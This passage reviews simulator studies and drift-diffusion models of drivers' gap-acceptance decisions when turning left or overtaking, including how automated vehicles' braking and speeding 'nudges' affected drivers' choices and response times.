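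Combining every distance with every time makes it possible to separate their effects, but some of the resulting speeds are unusual for a town street. The slowest car travelled at 54 km/h and the fastest at 135 km/h.

Drivers turned ahead of the oncoming car in 47% of the 1,878 cases analysed. They were more likely to go when the car was further away in distance or in time, and the two effects were similar in size. Response times, measured from the car's appearance to the first press of the accelerator, averaged about 0.6 seconds. Drivers who went took longer to decide when the time-to-arrival was longer, but there was no evidence that distance affected how long they took. The regression coefficients suggest that they took less than a tenth of a second longer with a 6-second gap than with a 4-second gap.

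This effect is small but unexpected. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula had predicted in *Cognitive modeling of decision making in human drivers*, their slides on a seven-driver version of the experiment, that drivers would decide quickly to go when the gap was large, because the evidence for going would be strong.

### Why simpler models matched the choices but not the timing

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula fitted three versions of the drift-diffusion model. In the simplest, the drift and the boundaries stay constant during a decision. In the second, the drift changes as the gap closes, and the third adds decreasing boundaries. All three matched the drivers' choices equally well, but only the third reproduced the slower responses at longer times-to-arrival.

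Drivers' choices alone cannot distinguish the models. With a constant drift v, boundaries at ±B and no bias, the probability that a driver goes depends only on the product vB. The mean decision time is (B/v) × tanh(vB), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Halving B and doubling v therefore cuts the mean decision time to a quarter without changing the probability of going.

With fixed boundaries, this formula gives the slowest decisions when the evidence is balanced. If the boundaries are at ±1.3, the mean decision time is 1.69 seconds with no drift and 1.12 seconds with a drift of 1. Once a gap is long enough to favour going, lengthening it further should therefore speed up the decision. Fixed boundaries also make it hard to explain why time-to-arrival affected the timing but distance did not, because both act on the decision through the combined gap.

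The decreasing boundary depends on time-to-arrival alone:

b(t) = ±b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(TTA(t) − τ)))

Here b₀ is the boundary when the car is very far away in time, τ is the time-to-arrival at which the boundary is half of b₀, and k sets how sharply the boundary falls. If b₀ = 1, k = 1 and τ = 4, for example, the boundary is 0.88 when the car is 6 seconds away, 0.73 at 5 seconds, 0.50 at 4 seconds and 0.27 at 3 seconds.

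A driver who first sees the car 6 seconds away therefore needs much more evidence than one who sees it 4 seconds away. With the boundaries held at their starting values and a drift of 0.5, the mean decision time is 0.73 seconds for the 6-second gap and 0.24 seconds for the 4-second gap. Even if the drift at 6 seconds were twice as strong, the decision would still take 0.62 seconds. The interpretation is that a driver with 6 seconds has time to look a little longer, while a driver with 4 seconds must go at once or not at all, because the turn itself takes time. Drivers who hurry make more decisions that go against the evidence.

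Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula conclude that a changing drift and decreasing boundaries are both essential. Their comparison supports the need for decreasing boundaries better than the need for a changing drift, because they did not report a version with a constant drift and decreasing boundaries. Decreasing boundaries alone could have produced the pattern.

### How well the model fitted individual drivers

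The full model has eight free parameters, and Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula fitted it to each driver separately as well as to the group. It could represent both the drivers who paid little attention to distance and those who decided mostly by it. It fitted one of the 16 drivers poorly.

These individual fits are less reliable than the group fit because each driver contributed only about 55 response times, from about 117 turns spread over nine conditions. For the group fit, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula found the times by which given shares of each driver's decisions to go had occurred, then averaged those times across drivers. Pooling everyone's response times instead would have let the differences between quick and slow drivers stretch the distribution. The model followed the resulting distributions in eight of the nine conditions. The ninth, with the car 90 m and 4 seconds away, could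 not be checked because the drivers went only 11 times in total.

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula did not measure response times for decisions to wait. They considered asking drivers to press a button when they decided to wait, but pressing a button is less automatic than pressing the accelerator. The extra task might have added a delay to decisions to wait and disturbed decisions to go, so they rejected the idea. Only the share of drivers who waited therefore constrained the model's account of waiting. Pressing the accelerator is also an imperfect marker of commitment, since up to 15% of "go" trials could include a change of mind, in which the driver starts to accelerate and then stops to let the car pass.

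### Predicting a gap left out of the fit

A model with eight parameters might fit nine conditions well but fail to predict a new one. To check for this, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula fitted the model to the group data from eight conditions and predicted the share of drivers going and their mean response time in the ninth. They repeated this until they had left out each condition once.

The predictions still matched the data, though less closely than when the model was fitted to all the data. The largest error was in the response times for the car 150 m and 4 seconds away, which was travelling at 135 km/h. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula take this as a sign of some overfitting and suggest that such a fast car is near the limit of what the model can handle.

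This was a fairly easy test, because every distance and every time-to-arrival in a left-out condition also appeared in two of the conditions used for fitting. Only the combination was new, and the drivers were the same. The result supports using the model for other constant-speed gaps within this range, but not for a vehicle that brakes or accelerates during the decision.

### An automated vehicle that changes speed

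Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues addressed that problem in the second experiment. They borrowed the idea of a nudge from behavioural economics, where it means a small change in how a choice is presented that shifts what people choose without removing any option. In their experiment, a vehicle nudges a driver when it briefly slows down or speeds up, then returns to its original speed. A vehicle with the right of way might do this to make a waiting driver's behaviour more predictable without disrupting its own journey much.

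The participants were 16 men and 3 women, aged 22 to 28, recruited on a university campus. Before each left turn, a truck blocked their view of the junction. Once they had stopped behind the truck, it moved off and revealed a car 80 m away. Participants knew from the instructions that this car was fully autonomous. Its front seats were empty, and it had no external display.

The vehicle started at 17.8 or 14.5 m/s, so it was 4.5 or 5.5 seconds away. It kept that speed for the first quarter of a second and then followed one of five profiles. Each driver met every combination of profile and starting speed 20 times, giving 3,800 turns in total. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues also included some vehicles that were very close and fast or very distant and slow, to keep drivers from getting used to always going or always waiting.

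The table shows the profiles, with times-to-arrival calculated for the vehicle that starts at 14.5 m/s.

| Profile | Acceleration, 0.25–1.25 s | Acceleration, 1.25–2.25 s | Speed at 2.25 s | Time-to-arrival at 1.25 s | Time-to-arrival at 2.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long speeding up | +4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | 22.5 m/s | 3.23 s | 1.74 s |
| Speeding nudge | +4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 14.5 m/s | 3.23 s | 2.98 s |
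| Constant speed | 0 | 0 | 14.5 m/s | 4.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Slowing nudge | −4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | 14.5 m/s | 6.05 s | 3.53 s |
| Long slowing | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 6.5 m/s | 6.05 s | 8.44 s |

Either nudge moves the vehicle only 4 m from where it would otherwise have been. The slowing nudge therefore delays the vehicle by about a quarter of a second.

### What drivers did

Drivers were more likely to go when the vehicle made a slowing nudge than when it held its speed. In the logistic regression, the slowing nudge had a coefficient of 0.50 (p < 0.001), multiplying the odds of going by about 1.6. Long slowing had a coefficient of 1.50, multiplying the odds by 4.5, and long speeding up roughly halved them. The speeding nudge had no significant effect.

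The percentages in the next table follow from the regression coefficients and apply to a driver with an average tendency to go. The last column gives the chance that such a driver would report the vehicle's behaviour as odd if they had decided to wait.

| Profile | Coefficient for going | Going, 4.5 s gap | Going, 5.5 s gap | Negative rating after waiting, 5.5 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long speeding up | −0.78 | 13% | 48% | 2% |
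| Speeding nudge | −0.13 (not significant) | 22% | 64% | 4% |
| Constant speed | (reference) | 25% | 67% | 3% |
| Slowing nudge | 0.50 | 35% | 77% | 6% |
| Long slowing | 1.50 | 60% | 90% | 47% |

An extra second of starting time-to-arrival had a coefficient of 1.82, so the slowing nudge affected choices about as much as an extra 0.27 seconds. The nudge actually delayed the vehicle by close to that amount. Long slowing delayed the vehicle starting at 14.5 m/s by more than 5 seconds, but affected choices only about as much as an extra 0.8 seconds of starting time-to-arrival. Most drivers who went had decided before much of that slowing took place.

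Part of the difference between the two nudges arises because losing 4 m/s changes the time-to-arrival more than gaining 4 m/s does. At 1.25 seconds in the example, the slowing nudge has added 1.8 seconds to the time-to-arrival, while the speeding nudge has taken off only 1.0. A speeding nudge might also have a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With a standard error of 0.14, its coefficient could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.40 and 0.14.

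Even that range may be too narrow. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues allowed drivers to differ in their overall tendency to go, but the regressions that also allowed them to differ in their response to the vehicle's behaviour failed to converge. The analysis therefore assumes that all 19 drivers respond equally to the vehicle's behaviour, which tends to understate the uncertainty in the results.

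Nudges had little effect on how long drivers took to decide. With the slowing nudge, response times for both going and waiting were practically the same as at constant speed. With the speeding nudge, drivers decided to wait about 0.1 seconds sooner, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Long slowing, however, added an average of 0.26 seconds to decisions to go, mostly in trials that began with a 5.5-second gap.

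At constant speed, each extra second of time-to-arrival slowed decisions to wait by 0.23 seconds, but there was no evidence that it slowed decisions to go. Slower decisions to go at longer times-to-arrival had been the reason for using decreasing boundaries to model the first experiment.

### How Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues timed decisions to wait

The second experiment could measure this last effect because drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel as soon as they decided to wait. The first press of the accelerator again marked a decision to go. On average, drivers took about 0.6 seconds to decide to go and about 1.6 seconds to decide to wait.

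Response times were missing for some decisions of both kinds. In 30% of decisions to go, the driver had already started pressing the accelerator while the truck was still in the way, so the press could not mark a decision about the oncoming vehicle. In 11% of decisions to wait, the driver never pressed the button. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues excluded these decisions and 24 very slow responses, which reduced the 3,800 turns to 2,987. These figures imply that roughly 590 decisions to go and 200 to wait had no usable response time. Excluding them lowers the share of decisions to go from about 52% to 46%.

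The missing decisions to go are unlikely to be a random sample, because a driver whose foot is on the accelerator before the road is visible may be especially ready to go. These trials remained in the analysis of choices but could not be used in the model fits.

The one-second difference between going and waiting in the nudge experiment is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from how Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues measured the decisions. Drivers pressed the accelerator to go and a button to wait. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) later had drivers press a button for both decisions and found no evidence of a difference in mean response time. In that experiment, too, drivers often pressed the accelerator before they could see the oncoming car, which made response times based on the pedal too short.

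### Comparing eight models

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues built eight models from three yes-or-no choices. The boundaries could be fixed or decreasing. The accumulated evidence could start at zero or closer to one boundary. The drift could depend on the combined gap alone or also on the vehicle's acceleration, A(t):

s(t) = a(TTA(t) + b·d(t) − critical gap − c·A(t))

The weight c would be positive if drivers treated braking as a sign that the vehicle was giving way, in addition to responding to the time it adds. The models have between 6 and 10 free parameters. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues fitted each model to the pooled data from the 1,782 constant-speed, long slowing and long speeding-up trials, and kept the nudge trials for testing.

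| Boundaries | Acceleration term | BIC, no starting-point bias | BIC, with starting-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 5,050 | 4,610 |
| Fixed | Yes | 5,063 | 4,620 |
| Decreasing | No | 5,072 | 4,622 |
| Decreasing | Yes | 5,090 | 4,638 |

Adding a starting-point bias lowers the BIC by at least 440 points in every row, while the other two additions raise it. The acceleration term adds one parameter, which should raise the BIC by at most about 7.5 points with this many trials, but the BIC rises by 10 to 18. As with the pedestrian models of Giles and colleagues, the search must have stopped slightly short of the best fit in some cases, though the shortfall is tiny compared with the effect of the bias. The fitted weight on acceleration was also very small, which suggests that these drivers responded to braking mainly through its effect on time-to-arrival.

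The best model therefore has fixed boundaries, no acceleration term and a total that starts about two thirds of the way to the boundary for going. It outperforms the others because it predicts decision times more accurately. Models without a bias towards going predicted decisions to go about 0.3 seconds too late, a large error when the average is 0.6 seconds. They also needed an average non-decision time close to zero, which is implausible because drivers need time to see a car and move a foot.

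The models without a bias, however, predicted drivers' choices better. The models with a bias underestimated how much a long acceleration by the oncoming vehicle discouraged drivers from turning at the 4.5-second gap, and how much a long deceleration encouraged them to turn at the 5.5-second gap. An automated vehicle would need both kinds of prediction, and the BIC does not show that the preferred model is worse at predicting choices.

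The way drivers reported their decisions could also have inflated the bias. The model uses the same distribution of non-decision time for going and waiting, so if finding and pressing the button takes longer than pressing the accelerator, it cannot directly represent the extra delay. Moving the starting point towards going is one of the few ways it can make "go" decisions faster than "wait" decisions. Fitting a version with a separate non-decision time for each response would show how much of the bias remains, but none of the eight versions had this feature.

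### Predicting the nudges

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues then used the fitted models to predict the two nudge conditions. The preferred model correctly predicted that the share of drivers who went would fall between the shares for the longer manoeuvres. It also predicted that decisions to go would remain much faster than decisions to wait. The five profiles, two starting gaps and two responses give 20 distributions of response times. The model closely matched 19 of them, including seven of the eight it had not been fitted to.

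The model also reproduced an unusual pattern in one of the conditions used for fitting. When the vehicle started 5.5 seconds away and slowed for the full 2 seconds, most drivers who went did so within the first second, but a smaller group went much later. With the fitted parameters, the drift favours waiting until about 1.5 seconds after the vehicle appears. It then turns positive as the vehicle continues to slow, reaching about 1.06 at 2.25 seconds, so drivers who have not yet decided are likely to go. The same mechanism produces the second peak in pedestrian crossing times.

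The model's clearest error was to overestimate by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds how long drivers took to decide to wait during a slowing nudge. At the 5.5-second gap, it also predicted two peaks in the response times for decisions to wait, one early and one at around 2 seconds, but the real times had only one.

The drift explains the second group. At constant speed it is −1.23 after 1.25 seconds, which strongly favours waiting among undecided drivers. During a slowing nudge it is only −0.24 at that moment, so many simulated drivers remain undecided. The vehicle then speeds up again, the drift falls to −1.66 by 2.25 seconds, and many of them decide to wait. Real drivers often decided to wait earlier, when according to the model they had little reason to.

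This error matters more than one wrong distribution in 20 would suggest. Until 1.25 seconds, a slowing nudge is identical to long slowing, and a speeding nudge is identical to long speeding up. The model's training data therefore already included the same motion for the period in which most decisions to go occur. Only the later period tested extrapolation, and most decisions in it are decisions to wait. There, the model predicted the choices reasonably well but got the timing wrong for the slowing nudge.

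Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues tested the model on new manoeuvres, but with the same 19 drivers they had used to fit it, so the result provides little evidence of how well the model would predict other drivers' decisions.

### Stronger nudges and their drawbacks

The model can use the same parameters to predict drivers' responses to untested manoeuvres. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues simulated an oncoming vehicle that started 90 m and 6 seconds away, braked at 0.5 to 5 m/s² for up to 2.5 seconds, then accelerated back to its original speed. In general, longer and harder braking made simulated drivers more likely to turn but slower to decide.

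The strongest nudge slowed the vehicle from 15 m/s to 2.5 m/s. Even then, 2% of simulated drivers waited, because the total reached the boundary for waiting early and decisions in the model cannot change afterwards. These predictions still need to be tested in experiments. They may not carry over to other manoeuvres, since Mohammad and colleagues found no detectable effect of similar slowing nudges on overtaking.

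Drivers also objected more to the stronger manoeuvres. Participants could press another button whenever the vehicle's behaviour seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". They did so overwhelmingly for long slowing, and mostly after deciding to wait. These drivers had just given way, then saw the other vehicle slow to 24 km/h with more than 8 seconds still to go. Slowing nudges drew slightly more negative ratings than constant speed (p = 0.03), but negative ratings for these nudges were still rare. There was no button for positive ratings, so the experiment did not measure whether some drivers welcomed being let through.

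A subtle nudge can mislead drivers about how much time they have. At 1.25 seconds, the slowing nudge in the first table gives a time-to-arrival of 6.05 seconds, but the vehicle is about to speed up again and will arrive in 4.53 seconds. The chance that a driver goes rises from 67% to 77%, although the nudge adds only about a quarter of a second to the time available. A vehicle that used this nudge to make drivers more predictable would encourage more of them to turn in front of it with almost no extra room.

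Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues do not recommend such nudges for real vehicles yet. They point out that a slowing nudge is ambiguous, because the vehicle briefly appears to give way and then takes priority, and that passengers might dislike the braking. Every oncoming vehicle in their experiment was automated, so the results do not show whether drivers would have responded differently to the same movements from a human-driven car.

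## Simulator experiments on drivers overtaking against oncoming traffic

A driver who wants to overtake on a two-lane road is already moving, and the vehicle in front hides the oncoming traffic, whereas a driver waiting to turn left is stationary and can usually see the whole junction. To see whether there is a gap, the overtaking driver has to steer partly into the opposite lane. The gap closes at the sum of the overtaking and oncoming vehicles' speeds, so accelerating to overtake makes it close faster. Suppose these two vehicles are 280 m apart and would meet in 10 seconds at their current speeds. If the driver pulls out and accelerates from 45 to 80 km/h at 3 m/s², they meet in less than 8 seconds.

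Gray and Regan (2005), in *Perceptual Processes Used by Drivers During Overtaking in a Driving Simulator*, found that drivers often misjudged whether they could safely overtake in front of an oncoming vehicle. The models in this section cover what Mohammad and colleagues describe as the most common way to overtake, in which the driver slows down behind the lead vehicle, then pulls out and accelerates. They do not cover drivers who pass without slowing down first.

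### Timing a decision made on the move

An overtaking decision has no obvious start or end. Drivers may want to overtake long before they can see a gap, and those who decide against it stay behind the lead vehicle. Sevenster, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in drivers' gap acceptance decisions during overtaking*, worked out both moments from the vehicles' positions. In their definition, the decision starts when the lead vehicle no longer blocks the driver's view of the oncoming vehicle. If the driver overtakes, it ends when the centre of the car crosses the lane divider. If the driver waits, it ends at the peak of the swerve, when the car begins to return to its lane.

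The method was tried on 25 drivers, aged 19 to 58, who each made 84 decisions in a simulator with a 65-inch screen. The lead vehicle travelled at 30 km/h, slightly left of the lane's centre, so drivers had to swerve to see past it. Six oncoming vehicles kept them from overtaking early. As the last of these passed, another vehicle appeared 160 or 220 m away, stood still for 1.2 seconds, then accelerated at about 4 m/s².

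The acceleration makes time-to-arrival fall very quickly. For a driver at 30 km/h and a 160 m gap, it falls from about 19 seconds when the vehicle appears to about 8 seconds once the vehicle has been moving for two seconds. Because the vehicle always moved the same way, the experiment cannot separate the effects of distance and time.

Distance and drivers' own speed both had a large effect on their choices. According to the regression, an average driver travelling at 10 m/s has an 18% chance of overtaking at 160 m and a 79% chance at 220 m. At 12 m/s, the chance at 160 m rises to 54%. Drivers took about 0.25 seconds longer to decide at the larger distance, and 0.09 seconds less for each extra metre per second of speed.

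The effect of speed is difficult to interpret because drivers chose their own speed. Those who overtook were already accelerating while they decided, and their speed changed by about 4 m/s more over that period than that of drivers who waited. Some may have begun to speed up before they could see the oncoming vehicle because they were already inclined to overtake. In that case, a high speed at the start of the decision partly reflects that inclination rather than causing it.

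Drivers who overtook also decided 0.7 seconds sooner than those who waited. Sevenster and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been inclined to take the gap after waiting behind a slow vehicle for six others to pass. They add that the difference may instead come from how decision times were measured, because a car can cross the lane divider before its driver has finally decided to go, and a driver can decide to wait before the swerve reaches its peak.

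### Eight ways to include the driver's own speed

Mohammad and colleagues adapted the left-turn model to these data in 2023. They excluded decisions with missing or unrealistic response times, which left 1,758 of the 2,097, and sorted the drivers' starting speeds into three groups. They then built eight models, which differed in whether speed affected the drift, the boundaries or the starting point.

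In four of the models, the starting point Z depends on the driver's speed at the start of the decision, v₀:

Z = 2B / (1 + e^(−g(v₀ − u))) − B

Here B is the height of the boundary when the decision starts, u is the speed at which the driver has no bias, and g sets how strongly speed shifts the starting point. The total always starts between the two boundaries, closer to the one for overtaking at speeds above u and closer to the one for waiting at speeds below u.

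Mohammad and colleagues checked each model against six patterns in the data. Drivers overtook more often when the distance was greater and when they were driving faster. They took longer to decide to wait than to decide to overtake, and both decisions took longer at the greater distance. At higher speeds they decided to overtake sooner, but their speed did not affect how long they took to decide to wait. The table shows how many of these patterns each model matched, with its number of free parameters in brackets.

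| Own speed in the drift | Boundaries fall with | Constant starting point | Starting point shifts with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time-to-arrival | 3 (9) | 6 (10) |
| Yes | Time-to-arrival | 3 (10) | 6 (11) |
| No | Combined gap | 3 (8) | 6 (9) |
| Yes | Combined gap and own speed | 3 (9) | 5 (10) |

Models that left out the direct effect of speed could not explain why faster drivers overtook more often. In these models, higher speed matters only because it makes the vehicles meet sooner, which favours waiting. Adding speed to the drift corrected the predicted choices but not the predicted decision times. At higher speeds, drivers decided to overtake more quickly but took just as long to decide to wait. A model with constant drift and boundaries cannot reproduce this pattern, because a change in drift makes both kinds of decision faster or both slower.

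Moving the starting point towards overtaking makes decisions to overtake faster and decisions to wait slower. But a faster driver also has a shorter time-to-arrival, which pushes the total towards waiting, so decisions to wait can take about as long as before.

Mohammad and colleagues preferred the simplest model that matched all six patterns, which has nine parameters. Its fitted values for g and u are 0.14 and 5.8 m/s. The decision process starts 15% of the way from zero to the overtaking boundary for a driver travelling at 8 m/s, and 41% of the way for one travelling at 12 m/s. The lead vehicle travelled at 8.3 m/s, so a driver keeping pace with it was already biased towards overtaking.

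There is a good reason to put speed in the starting point: drivers know their own speed before they can see the oncoming vehicle, and Bontje and colleagues note that a bias makes theoretical sense when people have relevant information before the evidence arrives. But the comparison is a fairly weak test. Mohammad and colleagues judged each pattern as matched or not, using averages across all drivers. People who habitually drive fast may also accept shorter gaps, and fitting the pooled data cannot separate this from an effect of speed on each decision.

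Models of emergency braking and steering have since reused the speed-dependent starting point. One of them, in *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), also makes the drift depend on the driver's initial speed. According to Bontje and colleagues, the two publications that use these models report the same simulator experiment, so they count as one further test of the idea.

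### An oncoming vehicle that slows down

In their 2024 experiment, Mohammad and colleagues varied distance and time-to-arrival separately and had the oncoming vehicle change speed. The participants were 15 men and 15 women aged 18 to 35. Cruise control kept each driver behind a truck until three oncoming vehicles had passed. A beep then signalled to drivers that they had full control, and the truck slowed from 60 to 45 km/h over 4 seconds to make them want to overtake.

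As the driver began to steer out of the lane, an oncoming vehicle appeared 240 or 280 m ahead, 6 or 10 seconds from meeting the driver's car. It either held its speed or decelerated for 2 seconds, at 2.5 m/s² (a weak nudge) or 5 m/s² (a strong nudge), and then returned to its original speed over another 2 seconds.

Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether drivers behave differently when they believe a person is driving the oncoming vehicle. In one session, participants believed that the experimenter was driving it from a second simulator. The experimenter sat out of view and pretended to drive with a disconnected steering wheel, while participants wore noise-cancelling headphones. In the other session, participants were told that the vehicle was automated. The vehicle followed the same preprogrammed movements in both sessions, but the "human-driven" version had an animated driver, while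 the automated one had an empty seat and a laser sensor on its roof. This design reversed the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is automatic.

Each participant completed 130 trials, including 10 with a 2-second gap to discourage them from overtaking every time. Without these, about 3,600 decisions remained, of which Mohammad and colleagues used 3,438 to analyse choices and 3,109 to analyse response times and fit the models. They excluded 19 trials because of collisions. They also excluded 225 trials from the timing analysis because the driver seemed to respond in less than half a second. In some of these 225 trials, the driver may have decided to overtake before they could see the gap. As in the left-turn experiment, excluding such trials could make drivers seem less inclined to overtake than they were.

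### Effects of distance, time and own speed

The next table gives the chance that an average driver overtakes when the oncoming vehicle is automated and keeps a constant speed. The chances come from the regression coefficients and apply to participants who met the automated vehicle first. The oncoming speeds are based on an assumed driver speed of 45 km/h.

| Starting gap | Speed of oncoming vehicle | Chance of overtaking |
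|---|---|---|
| 240 m, 6 s | 99 km/h | 16% |
| 240 m, 10 s | 41 km/h | 38% |
| 280 m, 6 s | 123 km/h | 57% |
| 280 m, 10 s | 56 km/h | 81% |

An extra 40 m to the oncoming car multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 6.8, and an extra 4 seconds multiplied them by about 3.2. Drivers were therefore more likely to overtake when the oncoming car was 280 m away at 123 km/h than when it was 240 m away at 41 km/h, although the faster car left them 4 seconds less.

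Drivers also overtook more often when they were driving faster (p < 0.001), even though their speeds varied little, averaging 13.1 m/s in the slower half of the trials and 14.4 m/s in the faster half. As in the experiment by Sevenster and colleagues, speed may partly reflect eagerness to overtake. The truck was slowing down when drivers took control, so those who pulled out early would still have been going faster.

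Decisions to overtake were 1.15 seconds faster than decisions to wait. Drivers took about 0.1 seconds longer to decide to overtake and 0.2 seconds longer to decide to wait when the oncoming vehicle was 10 seconds away instead of 6. The greater distance to the oncoming vehicle added about a quarter of a second to decisions to wait but had no clear effect on decisions to overtake. Drivers also became slightly less likely to overtake as each session went on.

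### No detectable effect of slowing

Neither the weak nudge (p = 0.56) nor the strong nudge (p = 0.51) had a detectable effect on how often drivers overtook, and neither affected response times. Mohammad and colleagues had expected both nudges to encourage overtaking. The strong nudge slows the slowest vehicle in the table from 41 km/h to about 5 km/h, and after 2 seconds it has raised the time-to-arrival from 8 to about 14 seconds.

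The strong nudge may still have had a small effect. Its coefficient is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.27. It is therefore unlikely to be as large as the 0.50 for the slowing nudge in the left-turn experiment, where the vehicle was only 80 m away. But the complete manoeuvre leaves the vehicle only 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which gives the driver 0.4 to 0.8 seconds more. Judging by the effect of starting time-to-arrival, that much extra time should produce a coefficient of only about 0.12 to 0.24. Drivers could therefore have responded in proportion to the time they gained without the experiment detecting it.

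Drivers may also have been unable to see the vehicle slowing. After one second of the strong nudge, the vehicle is 2.5 m further away than it would have been at constant speed, or about 1% at these distances. After two seconds the difference is about 5%. Mohammad and colleagues do not know whether human eyesight or the simulator was the limit, as the screen may have been too coarse to show such small changes. Participants did distinguish starting times of 6 and 10 seconds, so they could see large differences in how fast the gap was closing. A test on a real road or with a sharper display would help settle the question.

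The participants' age may also have affected their decisions. Mohammad and colleagues note that people of this age tend to take more risks in driving simulators, possibly because of experience with video games, and that this could make them less sensitive to what the oncoming vehicle does. The participants overtook in about half of the trials, with gaps of 6 to 10 seconds, whereas the TU Delft course text gives an acceptable overtaking gap of around 20 seconds. Their critical gaps are therefore a poor guide to those of drivers on real roads.

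### No detectable effect of who was driving

Participants overtook about as often in front of the automated vehicle as in front of the supposedly human-driven one (p = 0.96), and response times did not differ clearly either. However, because the regression includes an interaction between vehicle type and session order, that p-value applies only to participants who met the automated vehicle first. For those who met the human-driven vehicle first, the coefficient is 0.23 in favour of overtaking in front of that vehicle. The effect of vehicle type did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.35), and averaging their coefficients gives 0.12, or about 3 percentage points when the chance of overtaking is near 50%.

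A few participants overtook more often in front of the human-driven vehicle and a few did the opposite, which the averages do not show. Participants rated how safe they felt at an average of 3.9 out of 5 in both sessions. When asked whether the two vehicles had behaved differently, their answers averaged 3.1, close to the midpoint of the scale, but varied widely.

Mohammad and colleagues do not report whether participants believed the deception, so some may not have. The result also depends on what participants knew about automated vehicles. Nobody had told them how the automated vehicle would behave, and in studies that gave drivers this kind of information beforehand, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles.

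### Refitting the model

The 2024 analysis compared two models with fixed boundaries, one with a constant starting point and one whose starting point shifts with the driver's speed, as in the formula above. The speed-dependent version has eight free parameters and matched all ten patterns Mohammad and colleagues looked for, while the constant version matched nine. Decreasing boundaries did not improve the fit. The new model also fitted the data from Sevenster and colleagues about as well as the 2023 model, whose boundaries hardly decreased.

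Faster drivers overtook more often, and this was the only pattern that separated the two models. The model with a constant starting point could not reproduce it. The simulator adjusted the oncoming vehicle's speed to the driver's so that the two always met after the intended 6 or 10 seconds. The driver's speed therefore did not affect the gap, and the models could represent its effect only through the starting point. Because neither model let speed affect the drift directly, this comparison cannot show that speed should act on the starting point instead. That conclusion still depends on the 2023 comparison.

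In the preferred model, a = 0.05, b = 0.52 and the critical gap is 148. The boundaries are at ±1.4, and non-decision time averages 0.53 seconds. The starting-point parameters are g = 0.11 and u = 8.48 m/s, so the starting point is 0.35 for a driver at 13.1 m/s and 0.44 for one at 14.4 m/s.

With these values, the evidence favours overtaking only briefly, even for the largest gap. When the oncoming vehicle starts 280 m and 10 seconds away, the combined gap is 10 + 0.52 × 280, or about 156, and the drift is 0.38. The drift falls to zero after half a second and to −0.40 after one second. When the vehicle starts 240 m away, the drift is negative from the start. In the model, decisions to overtake therefore depend heavily on the starting-point bias and on noise early in the decision, which helps explain why they are so much faster than decisions to wait.

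The high weight on distance also helps the model reproduce the lack of response to nudges. One second of strong slowing adds at most about 2.5 seconds to the time-to-arrival, which raises the drift by only 0.13, and the extra 2.5 m of distance adds another 0.07. But Mohammad and colleagues included the nudge trials in the fit, so this is not a prediction. If the screen kept drivers from noticing the slowing, the fit may have compensated by reducing the relative weight on time-to-arrival.

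The two overtaking studies support the same form of model, but their parameters differ greatly. In the 2023 study, the weight on distance was 0.11 and the critical gap was 47. With those values, the drift for a vehicle 280 m and 10 seconds away would start at −0.43, compared with 0.38 using the other study's values. Each experiment used only two distances, which may not be enough to estimate the weight reliably. Neither study tested its parameters on data that had not been used to fit them, so an automated vehicle could not safely use either set on a different road.

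### When has a driver decided to overtake?

Some of the ten patterns depend on how Mohammad and colleagues timed decisions to overtake. They could not use the moment when the car crossed the lane divider. The truck was further to the left than the lead vehicle had been in the earlier experiment, so drivers had often reached or crossed the divider before they could properly see the road ahead. Instead, they treated the decision as ending when the car's acceleration exceeded 3 m/s², which is close to full throttle. They reasoned that drivers looking for a gap rarely accelerate, because they are so close to the truck.

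In an earlier version of the analysis, Mohammad and colleagues compared this acceleration threshold with the lane-divider method and with the moment when the car was fully in the opposite lane. The effects of nudges and vehicle type did not depend on the method. However, the effect of distance on the timing of decisions to overtake was different under the acceleration threshold than under the other two methods, and own speed had no effect on response times under only some of the methods. Both results are among the patterns that the preferred model had to match.

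The threshold also marks when a driver starts accelerating hard, which may be later than the decision. A cautious driver who accelerates gently could reach 3 m/s² late or never. Mohammad and colleagues recorded only the final outcome, so a driver who braked before overtaking counts as having overtaken, and one who began to overtake but pulled back in counts as having waited. The model cannot represent either change of mind, although a driver who pulls back in has already spent time in the oncoming vehicle's lane.

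## What the three fitted models share and where they differ

In the crossing, left-turn and overtaking models, the gap sets the drift from moment to moment, noise pushes the accumulated evidence up and down, and the person acts when it reaches a boundary. The table compares one version of each: the crossing model of Pekkanen and colleagues, the preferred model from the nudge experiment of Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, and the 2024 overtaking model of Mohammad and colleagues. In all three studies, some of the approaching vehicles changed speed.

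| | Crossing | Left turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence input | Time-to-arrival, distance, change in time-to-arrival, display | Time-to-arrival, distance | Time-to-arrival, distance |
| Boundary | One, fixed | Two, fixed | Two, fixed |
| Starting point | Zero | 67% of the way to going | Depends on own speed: 25% of the way to overtaking at 13.1 m/s |
| Responses timed | Crossing | Going and waiting | Overtaking and waiting |
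| Participant's own speed | Standing still | Stopped | About 13 to 14 m/s |
| Old evidence fades | Yes | No | No |
| Average non-decision time | None | 0.19 s | 0.53 s |

These differences could come from the people, the task or the method. Age is unlikely to explain much, since most participants were in their twenties. But none of the eleven gap acceptance publications that Bontje and colleagues review covers more than one of the three manoeuvres, so differences between participant groups are mixed up with differences between tasks.

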